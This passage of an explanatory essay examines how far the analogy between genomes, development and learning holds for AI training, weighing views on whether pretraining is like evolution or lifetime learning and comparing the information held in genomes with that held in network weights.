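# Genomes, Learning and AI Training: How Far the Analogy Holds

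## The comparison and the terms it uses

An AI system's behaviour depends partly on how engineers built it and partly on its training data, much as an animal's depends partly on its genes and partly on what happens to it. People who write about AI often turn this loose resemblance into a piece-by-piece comparison. In the simplest version, a neural network's architecture (the fixed design of its layers, their connections and the operations they perform) and the code that sets it running correspond to the genome. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection, corresponds to an animal's early experience. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows and makes the model something like a helpful assistant, corresponds to later experience. Some writers match pretraining with evolution instead, which changes what every other part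 corresponds to.

Someone who accepts the comparison might infer that fine-tuning cannot erase the effects of pretraining, just as a few years at school cannot erase a first language. They might also infer that a system without genes for hunger or fear will have no drives of its own. Whether either inference is sound depends on details of the biology and the machine learning that people who make the comparison usually take for granted.

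### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked how to program a computer to pass for a person in a written conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing, and he thought a faster method was desirable.

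His alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He attributed an adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be slight enough to program easily.

Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this search to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the search to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it.

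Education is not part of these identifications. Teaching fills the notebook but does not change the hereditary material, which only the experimenter alters, between one machine and the next. The plain version of the comparison still divides things this way, and it fairly describes a laboratory that designs a new architecture, trains it, and keeps or drops it based on the results. The assumption that the notebook starts out blank is less secure. Turing offered it as a hope, and a little further on he allowed that one might instead build in a complete system of logical inference. He left open how much structure a learner needs at the start.

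Turing also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent, especially when it came from a well-tried design. Engineers who train large networks are now in roughly that position.

### Genes, development and chance

A genome is an organism's complete hereditary material, which in animals is mostly DNA. Biologists call an organism's hereditary constitution its genotype, and its characteristics, from size to behaviour, its phenotype. The genotype affects the phenotype indirectly. Each triplet of chemical letters in a gene codes for one amino acid, and a chain of amino acids makes a protein. Other stretches of DNA affect when and where cells make that protein. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) illustrates the consequences with the coats of mammals.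 One gene affects how pigment spreads through the hair, another affects whether the pigment is black or brown, and a third codes for an enzyme needed for any colour. If the third gene is defective, the coat is white regardless of the other two.

Development is the process that builds a body and brain from a fertilized egg. Cells divide, send signals to their neighbours and switch genes on and off in response. In the brain, they also grow connections that experience later alters. No gene contains a diagram of the result, and the genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain. Dietrich and DiMarco state that an organism's complete DNA sequence does not contain the information necessary to specify the organism. The outcome also depends on the developmental process itself and on the environments the organism passes through, including their order.

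Development can also hide genetic differences. Fruit flies normally have three simple light receptors on top of the head, but a strong enough disturbance during development leaves some flies with fewer. When experimenters bred from those flies for many generations, they obtained a line that had two receptors without any disturbance. The original flies had differed genetically, but normal development had given each of them three receptors.

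A genotype's norm of reaction is the range of outcomes it produces across different environments. In the classic demonstration, from the 1940s, Clausen, Keck and Hiesey cut young *Achillea* plants into three pieces and grew one piece of each at low, medium and high elevation in the Sierra Nevada. One genotype was the tallest at low elevation, the shortest at medium elevation and the second tallest at high elevation. Across all the plants, height at one elevation did not predict height at another.

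Heritability is easy to confuse with all this. It is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds share a home, so doubling the gap between the two correlations gives a rough figure:

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

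The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an example in which height correlates at 0.95 between identical twins and at 0.55 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference of 0.40 gives a heritability estimate of 80%. Geneticists call this calculation Falconer's formula, although Falconer rejected it because it ignores genetic effects that do not simply add together.

The 80% describes how people in that population differ from one another. It does not mean that genes supplied four-fifths of anybody's height, and it could change in a different environment. Memorial University's *Norm of Reaction* describes two breeds of cattle on poor free-range pasture, where one breed always gives more milk fat. Heritability there is close to 1, but nobody could work out from that figure how the breeds would compare in other conditions. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974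 that norms of reaction are the better guide, since every individual owes its phenotype to genes acting in "a unique sequence of environments". Measuring a norm of reaction means raising the same genotype many times in different conditions, which nobody can do with people, though the equivalent is possible with neural networks if expensive.

Genes and environment together do not explain all the variation in organisms' traits. Dietrich and DiMarco give the example of a fly with six small bristles on its right side and eight on its left. Another fly has five and seven, and over many flies the two sides have the same average. Both sides of a fly have the same genes and, in any ordinary sense, the same environment. Biologists call this kind of variation developmental noise. The differences between the fingerprints on a person's two hands are another example.

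### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. The architecture determines which operations happen and in what order. The weights are the adjustable numbers those operations use, and they hold what the network has learned.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) shows the procedure with a very small network. Its 200-line program trains a miniature GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. Karpathy writes that beyond what those lines contain, "everything else is just efficiency." The network learns from a list of 32,000 names to produce new ones, one character at a time. It has one layer, 27 symbols (the letters and a marker for where a name begins) and 4,192 weights, according to a summary of the project, The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026).

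Before training, the program gives the weights random starting values, called the network's initialization. A single number, the random seed, determines these values and all the other random choices in the run. Karpathy's program sets the seed to 42, so two people who run it on different computers get identical results, as raj8github explains in *How a GPT Works Line by Line*.

Training then repeats one kind of step, called gradient descent, a thousand times. The program takes a name, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every one of the 27 symbols. The program computes the error, or loss, as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Those rates together are the gradient. Finally the program moves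 every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × rate for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that the programmer chooses. (Karpathy's program uses a refinement called Adam, which adapts the size of the step for each weight.)

An untrained network assigns nearly equal probability to every symbol, so *p* is near 1/27 and microgpt's loss starts near ln 27, which is 3.3. After a thousand steps the loss is about 2.37, the same as if the network spread its probability evenly over about eleven candidates for the next symbol. Karpathy chose the architecture and the data, and training determined the final values of the 4,192 weights. The architecture also influences those values, because many settings of the weights can fit the same data and a given design reaches some of them more readily than others. Researchers call this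 tendency an inductive bias.

Pretraining a large language model is the same procedure at a far larger scale, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of letters. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, lists their training stages in order: pretraining, a shorter "midtraining", an extension to longer texts, and then fine-tuning on examples, on preferences and by reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at 5.93 trillion tokens and the fine-tuning data for the whole family at 45 billion, less than a hundredth as much.

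To fine-tune a model on examples, developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them, using the gradient step already described. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Turing defined reward and punishment for his child machine in almost the same way, with reward making the events just before it more likely to recur and punishment making them less likely to.

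Human judges are too slow to score every answer, so developers commonly train a second model on people's ratings. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this reward model as the environment in which the main model trains. Developers can do without the reward model where a program can check the answer. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum2's developers did so because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, and noise from a learned judge might have outweighed the signal. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, Verma (2026) distinguishes the methods by what a model gets from each: form from examples, taste from preferences, and judgment from checkable rewards.

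Turing pointed out that rewards and punishments convey little information. If a pupil has no other source, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Similarly, a model can learn from every token of a worked answer, but a pass-or-fail score gives it at most one bit for the whole attempt.

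In-context learning changes no weights. A user puts a few examples of a new task into the prompt, and the model often continues the pattern correctly. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Chris Olah, 2021) gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a striking case. GPT-3 needed an enormous amount of text in training and could then pick up many tasks from a handful of examples. Olah compared this "fast learning" with what nervous systems and immune systems do within one lifetime, and the slow training before it with evolution. Elsewhere the note compares the weights to DNA. Olah called the note rough and speculative, and these shifting matches are acceptable in a list of suggestions, though they would be a serious fault in an argument. The plain version of the comparison does not settle what in-context learning corresponds to.

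### When an analogy holds

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for each side. With the terms now in hand, the plain version of the comparison looks like this:

| Organism | AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | Architecture and initial code |
| Developmental noise | Effects of the random seed |
| Norm of reaction | Range of models that one architecture yields on different data |
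| Early experience | Pretraining |
| Later experience | Fine-tuning |

Hesse called the likenesses across each row horizontal relations, and the relations within a column, such as the way a genome and early experience jointly produce an adult, vertical relations. Most casual uses of the comparison consider only the horizontal relations, which are not enough to support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* shows this with an absurd example. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

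Hesse therefore required that the vertical relations be causal, and that the unfamiliar side not already be known to lack any essential property or cause found on the familiar side. In *Analogy*, a survey of research on the subject, Gentner (2025) summarizes Hesse's view that in a fruitful scientific analogy, the corresponding parts are alike and causal relations connect the parts on each side.

The standard objection to Hesse's causal condition is Benjamin Franklin's prediction about lightning. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. The fluid was also attracted to pointed metal. Franklin knew of no causal link between this attraction and the properties on his list, but he correctly predicted that points would attract lightning too. The encyclopedia concludes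 that Hesse's condition is too strict. But Franklin's list worked because lightning and the laboratory spark turned out to be the same thing, and nobody thinks that a genome and a network architecture are. When the two things being compared differ in substance, a list of similarities has to be supported by a match between causes.

An analogy can also keep researchers busy for years and still be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectra of the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later explained the spectra differently. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes predictive from conceptual analogies. A comparison may well supply useful concepts even if its predictions fail.

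The analogy between genomes and AI training holds where the two causal processes match closely enough for a fact about one to predict a fact about the other. Each row of the table has to meet this standard separately. The comparison between developmental noise and the random seed meets it only in part. Flies with the same genes and surroundings differ in their bristles, so one would predict that two networks with the same architecture and data, but different seeds, will also differ somewhere. The causes match to this extent, since in both cases small chance events early on affect everything that happens later. But nobody could work out from the fly how large the differences between the networks will be, or whether they will show up in behaviour at all, because nothing in the growth of a bristle corresponds to a gradient step.

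## Which stage of AI training corresponds to evolution and which to learning

The simplest version of the comparison treats pretraining as a model's early experience, but many people in the field think it corresponds to evolution instead. The choice affects how one judges a model's ability to learn. If pretraining is like childhood, a model that needs trillions of words to learn English learns extraordinarily slowly. If it is like evolution, that amount of text is unremarkable, and the fair test of the model's learning ability is what it can learn from a prompt.

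### The genome as code

The fullest defence of the plain version is Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a machine with the range of a human mind. The running example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
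|---|---|
| Genome | The code that trains and runs the Pac-Man player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the Pac-Man player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained Pac-Man player |

Evolution has no row here, because engineers do its job, as the experimenter does in Turing's scheme.

Byrnes wrote the essay to argue against a different picture, in which an automatic search such as gradient descent produces a complete general intelligence, much as evolution produced the human brain. In that picture the search does the design work, so the programmers have no idea how the result learns, and the result can go on learning without further help from the search. Byrnes thought this unlikely because automatic search suits programs that take little computing power to run but are too complicated for a person to write, such as an image classifier, which has to capture what trucks look like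 in all their shapes and colours. A learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rests on a few simple principles that a person can write down, and people invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

GPT-3's in-context learning was already an awkward case, since gradient descent had produced it. Byrnes conceded that the evolution analogy might hold if a system of this kind could keep extending its knowledge without limit, but doubted that anyone would build one. Engineers would have to solve the same hard problem twice, once in the algorithm that trains the network and again in the algorithm that the network runs. Training can also reward existing knowledge instead of skill at learning. If developers train a network to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz, it can do well by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology, and the more it already knows, the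 less skill at learning adds to its score. Natural selection avoided this problem because a genome has no room for the textbook's contents.

### Pretraining as evolution

Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, begins with differences between networks and human learners. A network is trained first and used afterwards, while people have no separate training phase. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, but fine-tuning a network to do something new takes a large dataset. Fine-tuning on one skill can also wreck another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, whereas a person's skills fade slowly.

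Buckman thinks gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. Like gradient descent, evolution is slow, draws on an immense amount of experience, and can lose old abilities while it produces new ones. In-context learning, like human learning, is quick, uses few resources, and works from a few examples. Some researchers take the differences between gradient descent and human learning as proof that neural networks are a dead end, but Buckman thinks they have compared the wrong things.

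Buckman also notes that, under certain assumptions, the average change that selection produces in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, so evolution is in the limit a kind of gradient descent. But many processes improve by small local steps, and neuroscientists model much of the brain's learning that way too, so the shared mathematics cannot show that gradient descent resembles evolution more than it resembles learning.

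Buckman also raises a problem with his own view. Large language models already have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn baby. He writes that developers may be packing more into the weights than biology packs into DNA.

Andrej Karpathy came to a similar view from practical experience. His October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts* calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A network with billions of weights needs detailed instruction before reinforcement learning can make progress, which Karpathy calls the cold start problem. Evolution solved this problem for animals. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, so they pretrain networks on data from the internet instead.

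In *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an early OpenAI project to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without pretraining. An untrained network that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Later agents start from a pretrained language model and work much better. This is decent evidence that pretraining plays the same role for a machine that evolution plays for a zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of birth, though it does not show that the two provide the same thing.

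Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Pretraining supplies the knowledge directly, so the analogy seems to fail.

Karpathy says that pretraining does two unrelated things. The network picks up facts from the internet, and it develops internal circuits for general tasks such as in-context learning. It develops these circuits because the internet is full of patterns, and a network that can continue patterns predicts text better. In his view, only the circuits correspond to what evolution supplies. He suspects that the facts do some harm, because models rely on them when a task requires something new. He wants researchers to find ways to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

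Patel's objection is right about current base models. A base model can give the date of the French Revolution from a one-line prompt, and no animal is born with knowledge of that kind. Karpathy saves the analogy by restricting it to part of what pretraining produces, a part he described as something to extract in the future.

### Pretraining as something in between

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei* that pretraining and reinforcement learning both fall between human evolution and human learning. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

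Models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than a person hears. Amodei explained this difference by their starting points: models start from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. On his account, pretraining has to build both what evolution built into people and what people learn for themselves, which would explain why it takes so much data. He also pointed out that once pretrained, a model learns and adapts very well within a context of a million tokens.

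Patel still wondered why companies put so much effort into building practice environments to teach models to use Slack if models learn so efficiently in context. Amodei replied that the purpose is generalization rather than coverage of each skill. Early language models, trained on narrow collections of text, generalized badly. Generalization improved with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, a model of that period could continue the list by a rough linear regression. Amodei expects broad reinforcement learning to have a similar effect.

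Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already been more sceptical. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he told Patel that he saw no human counterpart to pretraining. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever agreed that pretraining has something in common with both and "tries to play the role of both of these", but he thought the differences were large.

It is hard to draw predictions from an intermediate position. Knowing that pretraining is partly like evolution and partly like school does little to help someone predict whether a given habit will survive fine-tuning. The position needs a more exact account of which process lies between which others.

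### The two-loop formula

Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, provide the means to make one. They want to build machines that learn as autonomously as animals do, and they describe evolution and development together in three lines:

φ(t+1) = arg min L( A(0)…A(K), B(0)…B(K) )

A(0), B(0), M = Init( φ(t) )

A(i+1), B(i+1) = Update( M, A(i), B(i), Env )

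The symbol φ stands for the information in an agent's genetic code, and t counts generations. A is the part of the agent that learns by observing, for instance by predicting what comes next. B is the part that learns by acting and seeing what happens. M controls when A and B learn and what they learn from.

The second line describes birth. Init builds a newborn from the genetic code, with A and B in their starting states and M in the form it keeps for life.

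The third line is one step of learning. The agent interacts with its environment, Env, and A and B change slightly, as M specifies. This step happens K times in a life. The genetic code, φ, does not appear in the line, so learning does not alter it.

The first line represents evolution. L is the fitness function, though lower values are better, as with a loss. It is calculated from the states of A and B from birth to death, and "arg min" means the φ that makes L smallest. Each measurement of L therefore requires an entire life. Dupoux and colleagues expect that this kind of search would have to simulate millions of lives, each with millions of data points to learn from, which they regard as a serious obstacle. People would write only the fitness function and the environments by hand.

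The three researchers agree with Byrnes that current machine learning belongs in the inner loop, which runs from birth to death. The outer loop is the research community, with its rival teams, publications and shared code. Engineers also do the job of M when they decide that a model should first predict text and then go through reinforcement learning. In these terms, φ is the code, Init draws the random weights, and pretraining is the third line repeated many times, mostly on part A.

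In Buckman's mapping of the same lines, φ is instead the set of weights, and pretraining corresponds to the first line. Init starts a conversation, Update reads one more token, and A(i) is the network's temporary record of the conversation so far. The pretraining loss gives this mapping some support. It is an average over all the positions in a document, so a network that uses the first page to predict the second gets a lower loss than one that does not. One can treat the document as a short life and the average loss as a measure of its fitness.

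Amodei's position amounts to the claim that language models have three nested loops. Engineers revise the code, gradient descent revises the weights, and the conversation revises the temporary record. Pretraining is the middle loop, inside the engineers' loop and outside the conversation's. Byrnes compares biology with the outer two loops, while Buckman compares it with the inner two. A two-loop formula fits either pair, so we can't choose between them from the nesting alone. The choice must depend on what happens inside pretraining and whether anything similar happens in animals.

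### Sutton's objection

If pretraining corresponds to learning within a lifetime, it should resemble some way that animals learn. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks it does not. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a language model trains on situations paired with what a person did next, and that animals never receive data like that. Nobody gives a baby examples of how to move its eyes. Animals learn to predict what will happen, and they try things and see what follows. Schooling is a late development peculiar to humans, and Sutton noted that squirrels learn without it.

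Patel answered that children copy the sounds their mothers make. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation must first copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small layer on top of the learning that people share with other animals.

Sutton objects as well that predicting the next token is not a goal, since a prediction has no effect on the tokens that arrive. (Where the goals of animals and models come from is a subject of its own, and a later section takes it up.)

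Sutton's account of animals is too strict. Dupoux and colleagues cite records of imitation in several species as well as in children. They also describe how babies between six and twelve months get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse at telling apart those of other languages. They attribute this to learning by observation and put language modelling in the same category. Sutton himself lists prediction among the basic ways that animals learn.

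The remaining difference is that a token can be either an event the network predicts or an action it takes. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token and then receives the real one, but in use, whatever it predicts becomes what it writes. An infant does not say aloud its guess about the next syllable. Animals therefore have a fair counterpart to how a base model learns, but not to how developers turn its predictions into behaviour.

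Sutton is also critical of in-context learning. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he insisted that all learning is continual and that a system whose weights never change in use is not learning. He therefore rejects both Byrnes's and Buckman's counterparts to a lifetime.

### What changes, what survives, who sets the objective

The next table sets the two biological processes beside the two stages of a language model that people match with them.

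| | Evolution | Lifetime learning | Pretraining | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes in a population | One brain | The weights of one network | A temporary record of the prompt |
| What survives | Genes | What others learned from the individual | The weights | Any notes that the system saves |
| Source of the objective | Reproductive success | Largely reward circuits that genes help to build | The engineers' choice of loss | The prompt and the trained weights |
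| Data | One outcome per life, over a vast number of lives | Some years of experience | Trillions of tokens | Up to about a million tokens |

Pretraining looks like lifetime learning in what it changes. Gradient descent adjusts one network throughout training, as experience adjusts one brain, and it never rebuilds the network from a compact set of instructions. It also doesn't change the architecture or its own update rule. Evolution produced the brain's learning rules along with everything else, which is a large part of why Byrnes assigns evolution's role to engineers.

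Buckman has the better case on what survives. When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost except what it passed on to others. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes evolution as putting enormous effort into inner learners and then deleting each one. He argues that humans pulled ahead when they got around this loss by passing knowledge to their successors. The equivalent loss for a language model comes when a conversation ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying a model, with its weights staying fixed and each conversation starting afresh. The weights carry over from one conversation to the next, as a genome passes from parent to child.

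Many systems also work around this by writing notes for later sessions or summarizing a conversation that has grown too long. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats notes and summaries as the same thing in practice, and reports that some models handle notes badly. Kimi K2.5, for example, tended to bring up a stray note about apples whether or not it was relevant. Such notes are more like the ones people write for each other than like anything in biology.

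Byrnes's mapping doesn't fit well with the way a trained network persists after training. Developers can copy the network, fine-tune the copies in different directions and start the next project from one of them, whereas no animal begins life with a copy of an adult's brain. Sutton expects people to copy intelligent robots in the same way and let the copies keep learning, so that they don't have to train each one from scratch.

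The source of the objective also supports Byrnes. Engineers write the loss into the code before training starts, much as genes lay down the circuits that make food rewarding before an animal has eaten anything. Evolution has no objective written in advance, since selection is only the fact that some organisms leave more descendants than others. A network learning from a prompt has no separate loss to reduce, and how it responds depends on weights already set by pretraining.

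In amount of data, pretraining looks more like evolution than learning, since it uses far more than any childhood provides. Sutskever remarked to Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of what a model has, and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. In the kind of signal it uses, pretraining seems closer to learning. Selection gets one result per life, with no indication of which gene was responsible, whereas gradient descent gets an error at every token and computes a correction for every weight. Byrnes used the same contrast to argue that engineers could not imitate evolution, because a search in which each trial takes months would return only a few dozen bits of information. That is enough to adjust some settings, but the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, drew on many gigabytes.

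Which mapping to use therefore depends on the question. Thinking of the weights as a genome is useful for working out what a model will retain from one conversation to the next. But to predict how different training data would change the model, it is more useful to think of pretraining as experience, because the data directly change an individual network.

### Seven hundredths of a bit

Patel had a number that seemed to separate the two kinds of learning more sharply. He used Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so

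70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

When the same model reads a prompt, it saves some of its intermediate results for every token so that later tokens can refer to them. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Llama 3 70B saves 2,048 numbers at each of its 80 layers, and each number takes two bytes:

2,048 × 80 × 2 bytes ≈ 320 kilobytes per token

That is about 2.6 million bits, or 35 million times the figure for pretraining. Patel wondered whether this explained why in-context learning feels so much more like real intelligence. Karpathy mostly agreed, and compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book will often give a roughly right answer, but it does much better when the chapter is in the prompt.

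Karpathy's description is a good one, but the 35 million is a ratio of storage space, not of information learned. The network computes the cache from the prompt and the weights, so the cache cannot contain any information that was not already in one or the other. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and picking one takes 17 bits. Each new token therefore adds at most 17 bits of new information, and usually fewer, because the earlier text makes some tokens much more likely than others. The rest of the 2.6 million bits repeats information from the prompt and the weights in a form that lets the network process later tokens quickly.

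The figure for the weights is also an upper limit. Before training, Llama's random weights took up exactly as much space as they did afterwards, but they contained nothing learned from data. A short program and a random seed could have regenerated all 70 billion of them. After training, the weights can retain at most 0.07 bits per token on average. The amount can vary widely between passages, since a network may memorize one that appears thousands of times and retain almost nothing of one that appears once.

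The ratio of the two ceilings, 17 and 0.07, is about 240, far below the earlier figure of 35 million. As Karpathy said, a model can still retain far more about a token in the prompt than about a token in its training data.

A count of synapses also does not show how much information a brain stores. Byrnes argued that almost all human knowledge must come from experience because the genome holds less than a gigabyte and the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. After a reader objected, he added a correction saying that 100 trillion synapses arranged in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. He still thinks his conclusion holds under very cautious assumptions.

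### Whether a prompt can stand in for a lifetime

For Buckman's mapping to hold, in-context learning must also be the kind of learning that people do over a lifetime. Byrnes argues against this in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about a subject. He writes that no set of notes would let a fifteen-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert.

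Byrnes's argument starts with an Atari-playing network that improves from random play to expert play over a million steps of training. Suppose a network like a language model is trained on this whole process to predict each move, and its weights are then frozen. It may well imitate the player at one particular moment in its training. To imitate the improvement, it would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what the other network achieved by changing its weights a million times, and Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. He accepts that in-context learning can mimic a small number of such changes. Karpathy had told Patel something similar. Researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line, and they found something inside it that looked like a few steps of gradient descent.

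Byrnes also proposes an experiment in which researchers train a model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model will fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the network has only a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it must produce its next token. Because its weights don't change, it must then work through the unfamiliar ideas again for the following token.

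One reader replied that the model can write as it goes, and that once it has written a good explanation of a matrix, the cache entries for that passage can do for later tokens what changed weights would have done. The reader added that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations it can use this way. Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are only more textbook. Another reader mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana that converts a document into a small set of weight changes almost instantly. Byrnes did not count this as the open-ended learning he had in mind, though it does make the distinction between prompt and weights, on which Buckman's mapping depends, less clear.

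Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. If a model passed, a long prompt could teach it in something like the way years of study teach a person, and it would be reasonable to regard the weights as what the model inherits. If it failed, in-context learning would be closer to short-term memory, and pretraining would again be the stage at which a model acquires its concepts, as in the Pac-Man table.

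## What a genome passes on and how it shapes learning

Byrnes compares the genome to a model's code, while Buckman compares it to the model's weights. A large model's weights take up thousands of times as much space as its code, so the size of a real genome gives some idea of which comparison fits better.

### Counting the bits

DNA has an alphabet of four letters, so each position along it (a base pair) can carry two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs:

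3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

This is an upper limit, and it has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a list of the connections in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, assuming about 10 billion neurons. Identifying one neuron among 10 billion takes 33 bits, so 10¹⁵ bits would cover about 3,000 connections per neuron, but not their strengths. The list would fill 125 terabytes, about 160,000 times the capacity of the genome. Neuroscientists call this gap the genomic bottleneck.

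Small brains have no such gap. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and recording whether each one connects to each of the others would take about 91,000 bits. Its genome could hold two thousand copies of that list.

The same calculation can be done for an AI system. Karpathy's microgpt has 200 lines of code, or 8 kilobytes at forty characters a line. Its 4,192 weights also take up about 8 kilobytes, at two bytes each. Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, but its training code would take up only 40 megabytes even if it ran to a million lines.

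| | Instructions | Full list of connections or weights | List divided by instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 25 megabytes | 11 kilobytes | 1/2,000 |
| Human | 775 megabytes | 125 terabytes | 160,000 |
| microgpt | 8 kilobytes | 8 kilobytes | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 megabytes (assuming a million lines) | 140 gigabytes | 3,500 |

By size, then, training code is the better match for the genome of a large-brained animal. But the code sets a network's weights at random, so the network can do nothing useful until it is trained on data, whereas a genome produces a brain that works at least partly from the start.

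The neuroscientist Anthony Zador built an argument on this difference in a 2019 essay, *A critique of pure learning*. He claimed that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can spin webs and whales can swim soon after birth, and monkeys fear snakes. This would explain why young animals need far fewer examples than neural networks do, which many researchers had attributed to a better learning algorithm. The genome has to supply the circuits for innate abilities, and since it cannot list the connections, it must contain rules for wiring them. Zador thought this constraint might be useful, because a short rule has no room for the incidental details of one environment. If so, AI researchers could build faster learners by imposing a similar constraint on their networks.

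Zador's argument depends on short rules that produce specific skills. A short rule that wires up a large network is easy to write. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" makes a grid of any size. Rules like this repeat the same pattern, which may be enough for parts of the visual system but does not obviously give a rat its innate fear of the smell of foxes.

### A small network that generates a large one

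Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues looked for such rules using two neural networks. The larger one, the p-network (for phenotype), recognizes handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then 800 neurons, then 10 outputs, with 636,010 weights in total. The smaller one, the g-network (for genome), generates those weights.

Every neuron in the p-network has a label of ten binary digits. An input neuron's label gives the row and column of its pixel. For each connection, the researchers feed the g-network the labels of the two neurons it joins, and the g-network outputs the connection's weight, or strength. The labels correspond to the molecules on the surface of real neurons, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets. The most accurate g-network had 1,973 weights, and the p-network it generated had 322 times as many.

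Training alternates between the two networks. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on 10,000 images. The g-network then trains to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels. It is far too small to reproduce them exactly, so it can capture only their regularities. Its approximations become the p-network's starting weights for the next round. The researchers ran 500 rounds.

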